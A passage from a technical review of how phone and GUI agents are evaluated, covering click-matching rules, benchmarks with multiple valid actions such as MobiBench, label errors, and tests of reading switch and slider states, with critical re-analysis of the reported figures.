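| Makes random slips 20% of the time | About 16 | Scattered across controls and wordings |

The agent that doesn't recognise the heart and the one that makes random slips score about the same, but a developer would fix them differently. The tester also has to record what the agent tapped by mistake. Four failed attempts at the heart suggest habit if the agent tapped search every time, and confusion about icons if it tried a different control each time.

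XBOUND's existing data would allow a rougher version. The width and depth sets come from the same recordings, so many screens should have both a goal for the recorded action and instructions for other controls. A tester could pair one of each and count the pair as correct only if the agent gets both right. An agent that always taps the same control would score zero, although it could score 60% or more on the depth set alone.

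Another quick check is to run every screen once with "xxxx" as the instruction. If the agent's tap still matched the recorded action on half of the screens, a depth score of 76% would be much less impressive, because the agent could have got most of it without knowing the goal.

Rearranging the screen would help identify habits tied to a position. Wang and colleagues changed the screens as well as the instructions, and the models they tested sometimes clicked where the target had been before the page changed size. Zooming out to 70% lowered accuracy by 3 to 8 points. Changing the page's style and the order of its buttons barely affected average accuracy, but it reversed 14.9% of individual results: 378 went from right to wrong and 320 from wrong to right.

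### Grounding data and trajectory data

According to the revised XBOUND abstract, grounding data, which pairs descriptions of elements with their positions, mainly improves action matching (width). Trajectory data, which consists of recorded tasks, is more effective for instruction unification (depth). This makes sense because a grounding dataset can cover dozens of elements on one screenshot, while a recording shows how a goal leads to a particular next step.

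A recording also shows what people usually do on a screen, so training on trajectory data could raise depth scores by strengthening habits. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* gives some grounds for this worry. It reports that during fine-tuning, seven models' attention to the task description fell overall and their attention to the current observation rose. Attention is an indirect measure of what a model uses, but the paper also tests a remedy, which trains models to distinguish how well the same response fits different task descriptions when the rest of the context is unchanged. This increased attention to the task and raised the share of full tasks that the models finished in unfamiliar settings. The training method resembles a width test, since only the instruction varies.

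Training on GUI data may also improve some kinds of grounding while weakening others. UI-TARS-1.5-7B is Qwen2.5-VL-7B with extensive further training on interfaces. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, it was 4 points better than the original model when instructions named the target and 10 points worse when they described its position. GTA1-7B, which builds on UI-TARS-1.5-7B with reinforcement learning that rewards correct clicks, was far better than either model on positions. The training recipe for UI-TARS-1.5 isn't public, so it is unclear which part of it caused the drop on positions.

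Zhang and colleagues report a weakness in models with fewer than 7 billion parameters, and it affects both abilities. In the May version, OS-Atlas-4B-Pro is 16 points behind OS-Atlas-7B-Pro on width and 22 behind on depth. At least for grounding, this finding probably applies only to small models in 2025. Shi and colleagues report that Qwen3-VL-4B averages 65.2% across five grounding benchmarks, while the older and larger UI-TARS-1.5-7B averages 57.8%.

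Some agents split the work between two models. UGround, for example, only finds places on the screen, so it needs another model to decide what to look for. The planning bottleneck that Zhang and colleagues report arises when a GPT model is the planner. The planner might turn "play some Nina Simone" into "tap the play button", and UGround would then accurately locate the play button, which is the wrong control.

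Live results suggest that planning is not the only bottleneck. Shi and colleagues list AndroidWorld scores for several grounding models with GPT-4o as the planner. UGround-V1-7B completes 32.8% of tasks, Qwen3-VL-4B 68.9% and BiGrounder-4B 72.4%. They apparently ran only the two 4B models themselves, so differences in set-up may explain part of this very large gap. XBOUND's data could show whether planning is the bottleneck on single screens, because each width item has a command for the step as well as a goal. If UGround did much better with that command than with the planner's version, the planner would be the bottleneck.

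### Five kinds of error

Zhang and colleagues also looked at individual failures. They chose screens on which agents had scored below 60%, wrote new goals for them by hand, and sorted the failures into five types:

- **Not knowing what an icon does.** Asked to search with an image, the agent keeps tapping the ordinary search box.
- **Confusing similar icons.** Asked to like a post called "Edge of Dawn", it taps on the first post instead.
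- **Missing the target.** Asked for the cheapest flight, it taps the wrong place. This happens mostly with OS-Atlas models.
- **Getting steps in the wrong order.** On a page for customising a pizza, it taps "Add" before making a selection under "Choose Your Medium Pizza". OS-Atlas models make this mistake often too.
- **Misreading the current state.** Asked to remove "Salt" before updating, it doesn't notice that salt is already on the list and taps update.

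The first three are mainly failures of width, since the agent has to pick out and hit one control among many. The pizza and salt examples are closer to failures of depth, because the next action is a preparatory step and the agent has to connect it with a goal that seems to call for a different button.

The list is useful as a set of things to test, but it has no counts, and its explanations are guesses. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the errors to gaps in the training examples, but they did not train an agent on the missing examples to see whether the errors go away. Habit or word-matching would explain several of the errors equally well, since most searches start in the search box, the first post is the most prominent one, and "update" appears in the user's request.

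Models may also miss the target for different reasons. Wang and colleagues distinguish models that identify the right element but click slightly off target from models that name the right element in their reasoning but then make up coordinates. More precise clicking would fix only the first problem.

A tester could often find the cause by giving the agent a few more instructions on the same screen. In the image-search case, the tester could describe the image-search icon and tell the agent to tap it. If the agent succeeds, it can find the icon but didn't know what it was for. If it taps the search box again, the tester could ask it to go back or open the menu, and see whether it taps the search box for those too.

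## Which actions count as correct

Every score described so far depends on a rule for marking single actions right or wrong. In offline tests, a program usually does this by comparing the agent's action with a reference action. Changing either the details of that comparison or the choice of which actions to accept can move an agent's score by ten points.

### Comparing an action with the reference

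The program first checks the type of action, so a scroll is always wrong when the reference is a click. If the types match, it checks the details. Zhang and colleagues used these rules in XBOUND:

| Action | Counts as correct if |
|---|---|
| Click or long press (width set) | it lands inside the box around the reference control |
| Click or long press (depth set) | it lands within 14% of the screen from the reference point |
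| Scroll | it goes in the same direction: up, down, left or right |
| Typing | the text overlaps enough with the reference text |

The measure for typing is F1, which runs from 0 to 1. It combines precision *P*, the share of the agent's words that are in the reference, with recall *R*, the share of the reference's words that the agent typed: F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). An agent that types "Blue Train Coltrane" when the reference is "Blue Train" has a precision of 2/3, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.8. Zhang and colleagues write that typed text is correct if its F1 is below 0.5. That would fail a perfect match and pass random letters, so they almost certainly meant "above". Even if their code had the same mistake, it would hardly affect the width scores, because the prompt that filters the width set covers only clicks and long presses.

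The 14% rule comes from *Android in the Wild*. On a phone 1,080 pixels wide, 14% of the width is 151 pixels, so a tap up to 151 pixels from the target counts as correct. If the heart on the music player is 130 pixels from the shuffle switch, an agent told to "turn on shuffle" could tap the middle of the heart and still get credit. If the program measures vertical distance as a share of the screen's height, the region extends 336 pixels up and down on a screen 2,400 pixels high.

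The same rule can be too strict for large controls. If the demonstrator tapped the left end of a wide search box and the agent taps the middle, 400 pixels away, the agent fails even though both taps do the same thing. *Android in the Wild* partly avoids this by also counting two taps as a match when both fall inside the same detected box, enlarged to 240% of its size. It is looser about scrolls, which match if both are vertical or both are horizontal, so scrolling up passes when the reference scrolls down.

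Zhang and colleagues could have used boxes for the depth set too, since AndroidControl's accessibility trees contain them. Using the radius there may affect comparisons between agents as well as between the two sets. OS-Atlas models missed their targets most often, so a radius that accepts near misses may partly explain why OS-Atlas-7B-Pro does relatively better on depth than on width.

Other tests use different limits. *ElderBench* allows 50 pixels, a circle with about a ninth of the area. *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (Yu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses 14% of the screen width for its grounding score and the control's box for step success, so the same tap can pass one and fail the other.

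Leung, Xi and Zuo (2025), in *AndroidControl-Curated*, measured how much the click rule matters. They scored five models on AndroidControl tasks with high-level instructions, first by distance from the recorded point, then with the control's box, and finally with the box and a set of corrected items:

| Model | Distance from point | Box | Box and corrected items |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-R1-3B | 41.5% | 49.4% | 54.4% |
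| GUI-R1-7B | 46.3% | 53.2% | 57.5% |
| Infi-GUI-R1 | 59.0% | 67.6% | 70.7% |
| Magma-R1 | 57.6% | 69.1% | 75.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 61.2% | 71.7% | 76.5% |

Leung and colleagues define success as completing every step of a task, but the success rates in the table look like percentages of individual steps. Infi-GUI-R1 chose the right type of action 77.0% of the time in the first test. Over 5.5 independent steps, that rate would leave only about 24% of tasks without an error, far below the 59.0% in the table.

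Every score rose by 7 to 11.5 points under the box rule. For Qwen3-VL-235B, something else about the marking must also have changed, because its share of correct action types rose from 67.3% to 82.9%, and a rule about where clicks may land doesn't affect whether the model chose to click. The other four models' action types improved by about two points at most, so their gains are better evidence of the rule's effect.

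An agent can also fail the type check because its set of actions differs from the dataset's. For example, some agents have no command for opening an app. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) leaves out steps that call for actions a model can't produce, and reports results only for tasks where at least 95% of the steps remain. This is fairer to the model, but each model may then be scored on a slightly different test.

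A few such steps can greatly change an agent's score. In *MobiBench*, an offline phone benchmark, Im, Jo and colleagues (2025) found that GUI-Owl 7B completed 0.00% of tasks, but 36.22% when the researchers ignored two steps, opening the app and declaring the task finished. UI-TARS-1.5-7B's completion rate rose from 7.68% to 32.09% with the same change. The researchers suspect that the models saw too few examples of these two actions in training, since each occurs only once per task. A mismatch between the models' usual commands and the benchmark's would produce a similar result.

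### When several actions are valid

Even a perfect matching rule would mark some good actions wrong if the dataset has only one reference action per step. *Android in the Wild* gives the example of Android's back button and an app's own back arrow, which often do the same thing but are in different places on the screen. People who watched its agents on live devices usually gave them higher scores than the scoring program did.

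Scoring against a single recorded action can also reward changes that make an agent worse. Suppose a screen offers two valid actions and one invalid one, and the recording contains only the first valid action. An agent that splits its choices evenly between the valid actions scores 50%, even though it never makes a mistake. If further training makes it choose the recorded action 60% of the time and the invalid one 40%, its score rises to 60%, even though it is now a worse agent. *GUI-Libra* (2026) uses a similar case to argue that offline matching can be a poor predictor of live success.

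*MobiBench* has a list of valid actions for every recorded screen. Im and colleagues took 508 tasks in 66 apps from four existing datasets and kept one recorded route per task, for a total of 4,173 screenshots. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed actions that could reasonably advance the task. Then 27 non-expert annotators added missing actions and removed wrong or redundant ones. Finally, three people independently checked each step and decided by majority which actions to keep.

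The finished lists contain an average of 2.95 correct actions per screen. They are shorter for tasks from AndroidWorld (2.38), whose apps have simpler screens, than for tasks from Meta-GUI (3.38). Whichever listed action the agent chooses, it passes the step and then sees the next screen of the recorded route, with a history that matches that route. If it chooses an unlisted action at any step, it fails the whole task.

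Im and colleagues say that datasets with one reference have "up to a 66% chance" of penalising a valid action. The figure is 1 − 1/2.95, the chance that an agent would miss the reference if it picked evenly among 2.95 valid actions. This figure is too high even for such an agent if the number of valid actions varies between screens. For example, if one screen has one valid action and another has five, the average is three, which gives 67% by the same formula. The chance of a wrong penalty is actually 0% on the first screen and 80% on the second, or 40% overall.

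Real agents don't pick evenly among valid actions either, as *MobiBench*'s results show. With its best set-up, GPT-4.1 passed 42.72% of tasks when any valid action counted and 27.36% when only the recorded one did. So on 64% of the tasks it passed, it took the recorded action at every step. If those tasks had the dataset's average of 8.2 steps and its choices were independent, the recorded action made up about 95% of its valid choices (0.947 to the power of 8.2 is 0.64). If the tasks had only four steps, the figure would be 89%. An agent that picked evenly would almost never match eight recorded actions in a row.

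The chance of wrongly penalising a valid action from GPT-4.1 is therefore probably closer to 5 or 10% than to 66%. Such errors matter much less for a score on single screens than for a score on whole tasks, where a small chance of error at each step removed more than a third of the successes.

The number of valid actions also depends on who makes the lists. *OpenCUA* (2025) includes AgentNetBench, a desktop test of 100 tasks for which people wrote down alternative actions. *COGENT* (2026) used it to distinguish choosing any valid action from matching the human's action, but only 82 of 1,208 decisions had alternatives listed. Desktop software is unlikely to offer fewer routes than phone apps, so the annotators were probably stricter about which actions to list.

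### MobiBench's agreement with human judges

*MobiBench* reports 94.72% agreement with human evaluators, based on success rates for whole tasks rather than verdicts on individual actions. Im and colleagues tested one agent, M3A with GPT-4.1, on 105 AndroidWorld tasks and averaged three runs. Three judges reviewed complete live runs, while the offline methods scored the same agent on recorded screens.

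| Method | Tasks passed | Reported "fidelity" |
|---|---|---|
| Human judges, live runs | 32.27% | – |
| AndroidWorld's scripts, live runs | 30.63% | 94.90% |
| Any valid action, recorded screens | 33.97% | 94.72% |
| One reference action, recorded screens | 16.18% | 50.15% |

Im and colleagues define fidelity loosely, as how closely a method's results "align with human evaluations", but their numbers fit a simple formula. *MobiBench*'s success rate differs from the judges' by 1.70 points, which is 5.3% of 32.27, and subtracting that percentage from 100% gives 94.7%. The same calculation reproduces the other two fidelity figures to within about 0.02 points. Fidelity therefore seems to measure how close two overall success rates are, whether or not the methods agree on individual tasks. Two unrelated sets of verdicts with these success rates would agree on about 56% of tasks and still have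 a fidelity of 94.7%.

The results for different kinds of task suggest that errors in opposite directions cancel out. *MobiBench* passed the agent on 41.66% of medium-length tasks, while the judges passed it on 31.5%. On long tasks, the figures were 19.54% and 24.52%, and on the 16 tasks with the most crowded screens, they were 47.91% and 17.36%.

Im and colleagues attribute the last gap to how the test moves forward. Annotators tend to record the shortest route, so when an agent picks a valid but longer one, the test puts it back on the short one at the next step. This can't be the full explanation, because scoring against one reference action, which gives no credit for longer routes, also gave a higher result (29.16%) than the judges did on these tasks. A history of correct steps may have helped the agent, or 16 tasks may be too few for a stable result.

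The finding that scoring with a single reference understates agents by up to 16.09 points comes from the same comparison. That figure is the judges' 32.27% minus the single-reference score of 16.18%, so it combines the effect of missing alternatives with every other difference between live and recorded tests. Comparing the two offline methods isolates the effect of missing alternatives better. The gap between them is 17.79 points on these tasks and 15.36 points for GPT-4.1's best set-up on the full dataset, so the reported size is about right, although 17.79 exceeds the stated maximum. The evidence that *MobiBench* can replace live testing is much weaker. A table of which tasks each method passed would test this better than two similar totals.

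### Merging recorded routes

Other benchmarks still use recorded screens but let the agent's choice affect what it sees next. *MobiFlow* (2026) covers 240 tasks in 20 widely used phone apps. It reports that screens in a sample of popular apps had an average of 55.8 interactive elements, of which only 1.7 were relevant to a given task. Recording the useful routes is therefore much easier than recording everything an app can do.

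The developers record several ways of doing a task and build a graph by merging screens that offer the same next steps. Posting a comment on Weibo, a Chinese social network, takes about 15 steps. With 1.7 options at each step, there could be roughly 2,900 routes, but the developers report that seven recordings cover all the valid ones after merging and that the work takes under ten minutes. If the agent does something that isn't in the graph, the screen stays the same, goes blank or shows a prompt. *ElderBench* also merges several human runs for its offline tasks, and an agent passes when it reaches the end of the graph and reports that it has finished.

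*MobiFlow*'s 1.7 relevant elements and *MobiBench*'s 2.95 valid actions may be compatible. *MobiBench*'s count could be higher because going back, scrolling and typing have no button of their own, and because its annotators started from deliberately long lists generated by language models. Still, a tester who adopted the narrower standard would mark some agents wrong for actions that *MobiBench* accepts.

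*SMAN-Bench* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a much larger graph, taken from Mobile3M, a collection of about 3.1 million screens that automated exploration gathered from 49 apps. Language models wrote instructions for routes through the graph. The agent can move freely within the recorded screens and earns credit when it reaches key ones. For "I want a 16GB+512GB MacBook Pro M4 in the Midnight version", these are the screens where it chooses the memory and storage, the model and the colour. Two routes can earn the same credit if the agent chooses the same details, even in different apps.

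The graph still can't contain every valid action. Xu and colleagues use a fixed pool of search terms and treat any other search as invalid. An agent that types "Blue Train John Coltrane" could fail if the pool contains only "Blue Train", although a real music app would probably find the song either way. F1 scoring would accept the longer search, but a graph also needs a results page to show next.

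For a single-screen test, a list like *MobiBench*'s is the more practical remedy because it doesn't require the next screen. XBOUND has only one reference action for each instruction. On the music player, "play one of my saved songs" might start with the favourites page or with search, and an agent would lose credit for choosing the one GPT-4o-mini hadn't picked. Annotators could check a few hundred of the answers marked wrong to estimate how many were valid.

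### Wrong labels

XBOUND's generated items are at particular risk of listing wrong actions as valid, because nobody tried them on a device. The main text describes checking each action against both the one-step command and the larger goal, but the prompt that Zhang and colleagues print for filtering the width set covers only whether the action carries out the command.

If one label in ten were wrong and agents never matched the wrong ones, a perfect agent would score only 90%, and the differences between agents would shrink by a tenth. Wrong labels can also favour an agent that misinterprets an icon the same way GPT-4o-mini does, because it would get credit for the mistake.

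Human demonstrations contain errors as well. To find them in AndroidControl, Leung and colleagues collected the items that three models had all failed. A language model reviewed each one, gave a reason for the failure and proposed a new instruction or answer. Human experts then checked a large random sample of the proposals. The published examples show three problems:

- **Unclear task.** The instruction was to "get inspiration from literature artwork" by a particular artist on DeviantArt, without any indication of where to look.
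- **Several valid actions.** For "Look for a venison goulash recipe", the reference was typing the text, but the agent could reasonably tap the search bar first.
- **Wrong reference.** With literature search results already on the screen in the Artsy app, the reference was a swipe to the left that did nothing for the goal.

The corrections added 3 to 6 points to the models' scores, less than the change to the box rule did. It is unclear how common the errors were. Leung and colleagues say about 30% of the benchmark is flawed, but they also report that the three problems affect 24.13%, 8.12% and 37.63% "of samples", which adds up to nearly 70%. Those figures make more sense as percentages of the samples that all three models failed.

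Selecting items this way can only raise those three models' scores, since they had failed every item under review. If a model got credit for matching a wrong reference, that item stayed in the test unchanged. Checking a random sample of all items, without showing reviewers any model's answers, would give a fairer estimate. Magma-R1 gained the most from the corrections, perhaps partly because Leung and colleagues had trained it on 2,400 items from their corrected collection, which made it familiar with that kind of item.

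Some corrections also made the task easier. The new DeviantArt instruction tells the agent to explore the Daily Deviations section, which is part of what it previously had to work out. An agent that passes the new version shows it can follow a clearer instruction, but the old label may have been correct. This complicates comparisons with older results, especially as other groups adopt the corrected version. *Learning with Challenges* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) already uses it to test phone agents.

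### Vague requests, impossible requests and detours

Rewriting every vague instruction also makes it impossible to test how an agent handles one. On the music player, "play something relaxing" could justify pressing search, resuming the current song or asking what the user likes. *SMAN-Bench* has 100 deliberately incomplete instructions, such as "I want to buy a MacBook", with prepared answers about the missing details. *Mobile-Bench-v2* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), the earlier version of the benchmark, rejected questions about which action to take or what a control does, so that the agent couldn't ask for the solution. A single-screen test could likewise accept a relevant question as a correct action if the agent has a command for asking.

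Impossible requests also need their own action. *Android in the Wild* includes one for declaring a task impossible, which annotators used, for instance, when an instruction asked for the flashlight on a simulated phone. If the instruction was to turn off Wi-Fi and it was already off, they marked the task as successful without changing anything. GPT-4o-mini wrote the goals in XBOUND's width set by starting from a visible control, so the set would rarely test either case and would barely penalize an agent that always taps something.

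Adding impossible instructions is hard because a screenshot shows only part of the app. The music player screen has no delete button, but "delete this song" might be possible from another page. A tester who sees only the screenshot can say that no visible control deletes the song, but they would have to know the rest of the app to call the request impossible.

Harmless detours are common in live use. An agent might open the wrong menu, notice and go back, but *MobiBench* would fail it at the first tap. *UItron* (2025) reports that the same models consistently did better on live tests than on offline ones, and attributes this to the chance to recover from mistakes. Some of the gap could also come from correct actions missing from the offline answers. In its tests with advertisements and pop-ups, *SMAN-Bench* lets the agent leave the recorded graph for a few steps if it finds its way back.

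The agent can't recover from a mistake on a frozen screen, but the tester can still distinguish mistakes by the effects they would have. If the user wants to find "Blue Train", opening the app's settings wastes a step, while tapping the heart changes the user's favourites. Under XBOUND's rules, both are equally wrong. In a banking or shopping app, where a wrong tap might send money, a developer would want to count the two kinds of mistake separately.

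## Reading and setting the exact state of a control

To set a control correctly, an agent has to find it, read its control state (the current setting) and compare that with the setting the user asked for. If Wi-Fi is already on, an agent told to "turn Wi-Fi on" should leave the switch alone and report that the task is done, because a tap would turn Wi-Fi off. The agent in XBOUND's salt example missed the current state in the same way when it didn't notice that salt was already on the list.

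| | "Turn Wi-Fi on" | "Turn Wi-Fi off" |
|---|---|---|
| Switch is on | No tap | One tap |
| Switch is off | One tap | No tap |

An agent that finds the switch and always taps it gets half of these cases right, and so does an agent that never taps. Giving both instructions on the same screen reveals either habit, because the correct action changes while nearly all the words stay the same.

The tester also needs switches in both positions. Suppose an agent taps whenever it reads "turn off" and stops whenever it reads "turn on", without looking at the switch. It gets both instructions right if the switch is on and both wrong if it is off, so testing it on equal numbers of on and off switches would bring its score down to 50% too.

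### The state control benchmark

In *See, Think, Act*, Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025) built a large test from such pairs. They collected phone screenshots from six public datasets by searching for instructions with phrases such as "turn on" or "disable". Two vision-language models, Qwen-2-VL-72B and GLM-4V, separately judged whether each clickable element was a switch, what it controlled and whether it was on. Wu and colleagues kept only the cases where the models agreed. About 93% of the final items come from *Android in the Wild*.

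This left 40,918 switches, including toggle buttons and checkboxes. Each has two opposite instructions, one that requires a tap and one that requires the agent to declare the task complete. This gives 73,652 training items and 8,184 test items.

Eight measures separate the possible errors. When a tap is needed, three of them track how often the agent taps at all, hits the switch, or wrongly stops. When no tap is needed, another three track how often it stops, taps anyway, or taps where it would flip the switch. The last two are overall scores, one for the type of action and one that also requires taps to land in the right place. Wu and colleagues lowered the click tolerance from the usual 14% to 4% because switches are small.

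*See, Think, Act* doesn't report how often an agent makes the right decision for both instructions in a pair, but its figures put narrow limits on that rate. If the agent taps on a share *p* of the items that need a tap and stops on a share *n* of those that don't, the share of switches for which it gets both decisions right is at least *p* + *n* − 1 and at most the smaller of *p* and *n*. The table adds this range to the results from the paper's supplement.

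| Agent | Taps when needed | Hits the switch when needed | Stops when already set | Both decisions right | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.9% | 15.3% | 58.8% | 51–59% | 37.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.9% | 21.9% | 38.6% | 37–39% | 30.3% |
| Qwen-2-VL-72B | 96.2% | 53.9% | 79.0% | 75–79% | 66.4% |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 98.5% | 52.1% | 35.8% | 34–36% | 44.0% |
| UI-TARS-7B | 94.3% | 54.9% | 40.0% | 34–40% | 47.5% |
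| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 95.4% | 60.0% | 68.1% | 63–68% | 64.1% |

All of these agents tend to tap. OS-Atlas-7B tapped in 64.1% of the cases where the switch was already set correctly, and in 28.7% its tap would have flipped the switch. GPT-5 also tapped in 36.1% of such cases, but it hit the switch in only 3.0%, so its poor aim would have kept most of these taps from changing the setting.

GPT-5's overall accuracy of 37.1% is therefore a poor measure of how well it reads switches. It usually predicted correctly that a tap was needed but gave the wrong location. Wu and colleagues gave it the prompt written for UI-TARS, and an unfamiliar coordinate format may explain some of these errors. Qwen-2-VL-72B's score may instead be inflated, because the model helped write the labels and can get credit for repeating its own mistakes.

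### Knowing the state and acting on it

When an agent taps a switch that is already on, it may have misread the switch, or read it correctly and tapped anyway. To tell these apart, Wu and colleagues put the switch's labelled state in the prompt. Qwen-2-VL-72B's rate of unneeded taps fell from 20.7% to 7.7%, so misreading probably caused most of them. OS-Atlas-7B's rate fell only from 64.1% to 61.7%, so reading switches more accurately would hardly help it.

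Huang, Ju and colleagues (2026) also found that agents can notice a problem without acting on it (*Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?*). They paired ordinary instructions with ones that don't fit the same screen, such as a request to click the red button when all the buttons are blue. Some agents mentioned the conflict in their reasoning but clicked anyway. GPT-5 handled 76.2% of the ordinary instructions correctly but stopped on only 1.1% of the instructions that contradicted the screen. The more recent Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped on 11.5%.

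GPT-5's figure rose to 48.4% when it was prompted to check first. Prompting also helped on switches, where GPT-5's unneeded taps fell from 36.1% to 15.0% when Wu and colleagues told it to pay attention to the state. They conclude that prompting offers "no fundamental improvement", which is fair for AgentCPM-GUI-8B, which barely changed, but too strong for GPT-5.

Agents that receive the accessibility tree as well as the screenshot can also go wrong when the tree is out of date. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?*, changed a value in a web page's underlying text but left the screenshot unchanged. Given only the screenshot, seven models read between 85% and 93% of the values correctly. Given both sources, they reported the false text for 30% to 75% of the values they had read correctly from the screenshot. These values were mostly words and numbers, and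 capable models relied more on the image for icons and types of control, so the figures may not apply to switches. Still, a tester who supplies a tree should check that it matches the screen.

Misreading the screen remains a common problem in a fairly recent model. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (Choi, Ko and colleagues, 2026) used an AI judge to sort the errors of GPT-5.4-mini. On AgentNetBench, which scores single desktop actions, the most frequent label was misunderstanding the visible state, at 45.1%. The judge had a separate label for choosing the right target but clicking in the wrong place. However, the state label covers open menus and selected objects as well as switches.

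### StaR and its live tests

To fix this, Wu and colleagues use State-aware Reasoning (StaR), which trains an agent to write down the switch's current state, then the state the user wants, and then whether to tap. For the Wi-Fi example, the agent would write that the switch is on and should be on, and declare the task complete. The training data also includes ordinary phone tasks, with this reasoning added only at steps that involve a switch.

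| Agent | Overall before | Overall after | Hits the switch when needed, after | Stops when already set, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas-7B | 44.0% | 79.7% | 63.0% | 96.5% |
| UI-TARS-7B | 47.5% | 77.9% | 59.2% | 96.5% |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 64.1% | 79.0% | 60.5% | 97.5% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 53.6% | 77.6% | 58.9% | 96.3% |

The claimed gain of over 30% is in percentage points and applies to two of the four agents, OS-Atlas-7B and UI-TARS-7B. Most of the improvement comes from learning to stop when a switch is already set. AgentCPM-GUI-8B gained 29 points on those switches but only half a point on hitting the switches that need a tap. After training, each of the four agents still misses the switch on roughly four in ten items that need a tap.

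The contribution of the written reasoning is less clear. OS-Atlas-7B reached 73.4% when Wu and colleagues left out the step about the current state and 73.9% when they left out the step about the desired state, so each shortened version gave over 80% of the full gain. They didn't train a version that went straight to the decision, which would have shown how much the examples help without any reasoning about states.

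Errors in the labels are another reason for caution. In a hand check of 200 items, the labelled state was correct in 91%. An agent that read every switch perfectly would therefore be marked wrong on both instructions for about 9% of switches. The trained OS-Atlas-7B, however, chose the labelled type of action on 96.1% of items. If the hand check is representative, its choice must have matched a wrong label on at least 5% of items. Its training labels came from the same two models, so it may have learned some of their mistakes.

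Live tests avoid this problem because they use the real setting on the device. Wu and colleagues ran three of the agents on 20 tasks in an Android emulator, covering Wi-Fi, Bluetooth, alarms and settings in Chrome and YouTube. Four tasks started with the switch already in the requested position. A task with two parts could earn half a point. OS-Atlas-7B went from 2 completed tasks to 11, AgentCPM-GUI-8B from 4 to 8.5, and UI-TARS-7B from 7 to 8.

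The gain clearly carried over to live tasks for OS-Atlas-7B and probably for AgentCPM-GUI-8B. UI-TARS-7B gained 30 points on the recorded screens but completed only one more live task, which is no real evidence that its gain carried over. A live task also requires the agent to find the right settings page, and StaR starts reasoning about a switch only once the switch is on the screen. Separate results for the four tasks that needed no change would have shown whether the agents had stopped making unnecessary taps.

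### Setting a slider, date or colour

A slider may have a hundred possible settings, compared with two for a switch. *FineState-Bench* (Ji, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of exact settings with 2,257 items. The revised version (Ji, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has 2,209 items, divided among desktop, web and mobile screens. It covers 23 types of control, including sliders, calendars, colour pickers and resizable columns. A typical instruction is to move a volume slider from 45.2% to 77.7%, or to select 25 December 2024 in a calendar.

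The agent gets one attempt and answers with a point on the screenshot. For a drag, the scoring uses the point of release. Annotators drew one box around the whole control, to check whether the agent found it, and a smaller box around the part that produces the requested setting. For "set the volume to 75%" on the music player, the first box would enclose the whole volume slider, and the second would enclose a small area three quarters of the way along it.

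The revised version asks for two points, one to locate the control and one to operate it, and has four measures:

- **Localization Success Rate:** the first point is inside the box around the control as it is now.
- **Interaction Success Rate:** the second point is inside the smaller box for the current layout.
- **Exact State Success Rate at Locate:** the first point is inside the control's box in the target layout, and the control has the exact requested setting.
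- **Exact State Success Rate at Interact:** the second point is inside the smaller box in the target layout, and the control has the exact requested setting.

The last is the main score. The table shows it for each platform, next to the average for locating the control.

| Model | Control located, average | Exact state: mobile | Exact state: web | Exact state: desktop | Exact state: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
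| UGround-7B | 53.0% | 19.6% | 32.8% | 16.0% | 22.8% |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 42.0% | 12.8% | 7.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.4% | 17.6% | 11.8% | 0.7% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.0% | 11.5% | 1.9% | 3.4% | 5.6% |
| ShowUI-2B | 25.8% | 5.2% | 5.3% | 3.2% | 4.6% |
| GPT-4o | 24.8% | 6.2% | 4.5% | 2.2% | 4.3% |
| Jedi-7B | 12.7% | 1.5% | 8.3% | 0.8% | 3.5% |
| CogAgent-9B | 23.7% | 1.8% | 6.4% | 1.2% | 3.1% |

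These are old models, and even the best reached the exact setting less than a quarter of the time. The hardest platform varied by model. UGround-7B did best on web pages, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on phones and failed almost every time on desktop screens.

### What the gaps between stages diagnose

Ji and colleagues read the stages as a sequence. An agent that misses the large box has failed to find the control. If it hits the large box but misses the small one, it aimed too imprecisely. If it hits the small box but the setting is still wrong, it failed to set the state correctly. On this reading, UGround-7B fell from 53.0% to 22.8% because it often found the control but missed the small box.

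The final Exact State Success Rate adds almost nothing to the Interaction Success Rate, since the two are identical in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and platform. The screenshots are static, so the slider never moves, and the "resulting" state is a recorded label. In the volume example printed in the paper, the small box spans 2.2% of the screen's width, and any point inside it counts as a volume of 77.7%.

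The middle measures are also hard to interpret because the definitions and the number of items changed between the 2025 and 2026 versions, yet all the scores for the eight shared models stayed the same to the decimal. In the 2025 version, the third number was the rate of locating the control with the first action. In 2026, it is the exact-state rate at the locate stage. The most usable result is the drop from locating a control to hitting its small box, but it is only a rough one.

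Missing the small box doesn't prove poor aim either. To set a slider to 77.7%, the agent has to work out where 77.7% is and then point there. The printed prompts also ask for the "first interaction point", which for a drag could reasonably mean the handle's current position, although the scoring uses the release point. An agent that pointed at the handle would be credited with locating the slider but not with setting it. UGround-7B's results fit this pattern, as it located 82.1% of sliders and set none. On steppers, where the agent taps a plus or minus button, it located 96.7% and operated 80.0%.

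The breakdown by type of control is incomplete, however. Its slider percentages all fit a total of 95 sliders, but the benchmark has 291. Every model scores 0.0% on dates, colours, times, ratings and dropdowns, even for locating the control. Ji and colleagues describe this as a persistent weakness, but a model that finds most sliders, as UGround-7B does, is unlikely to miss every calendar. Missing data is a more likely explanation, so the benchmark's results are weak evidence of how well models set an exact date or colour.

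Another experiment gave the models a predicted box around the part to operate, which raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by an average of 14.9 points. Ji and colleagues conclude that finding the right place is the main bottleneck, because a verbal description of the control alone hardly helped. But Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 14.1 points even when it drew the box itself, so it evidently had some of the necessary ability already. It may have needed a clearer request or a second look more than better vision.

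### When the agent can look again

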